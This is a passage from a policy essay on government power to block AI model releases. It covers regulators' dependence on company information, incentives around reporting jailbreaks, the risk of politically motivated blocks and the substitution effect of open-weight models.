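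A small agency has to get much of its evidence from the companies it judges. Callander and Li, cited by Guerreiro and colleagues, found that more competition can make it harder for a regulator to get reliable information from firms that understand a technology better than it does. If that applies to AI, the competition that makes developers hurry their releases also makes it harder for a regulator to know which releases to stop. A regulator's wrong approval may even do more harm than a developer's wrong decision, because customers and other governments may trust an official verdict more.

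Regulators may also be too strict. If Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak is right, the government may have overreacted to it. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. With a shared severity scale, officials could leave a model on sale when a jailbreak offers nothing new, but they would still have to decide quickly.

A regulator that reacts harshly to reports of jailbreaks can make safeguards worse. Anthropic has promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. But if a report might lead to a shutdown, a company has a reason to call the next jailbreak insignificant, and a researcher who depends on the company for access has a reason to keep quiet. A regulator that wants honest reports therefore has to respond mildly to minor jailbreaks.

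The power to stop releases also gives officials a way to punish companies they dislike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's part in choosing who gets early access under the June order could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware notes that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company was challenging in court. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and letting companies appeal would reduce this danger, but both are hard to do when the tests are classified.

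Blocking a model with safeguards may push users towards one with fewer. If the blocked model is months ahead of the alternatives, attackers who switch get weaker help, so blocking it still reduces risk. If an open-weight model is just as good, blocking the safeguarded one mostly affects honest customers, who then pay developers that take less care.

A government can't easily solve this by blocking the open model too. Gottheimer has also proposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, but MeriTalk reports that it would apply only to government devices and to software that agencies buy. Even a broader ban would have little effect on criminals who had already downloaded the weights. An outside body's power to refuse releases is therefore most useful when it applies to the leading models before other developers catch up. It also has to cover developers that would publish their weights, as well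 as those that would sell access with safeguards.
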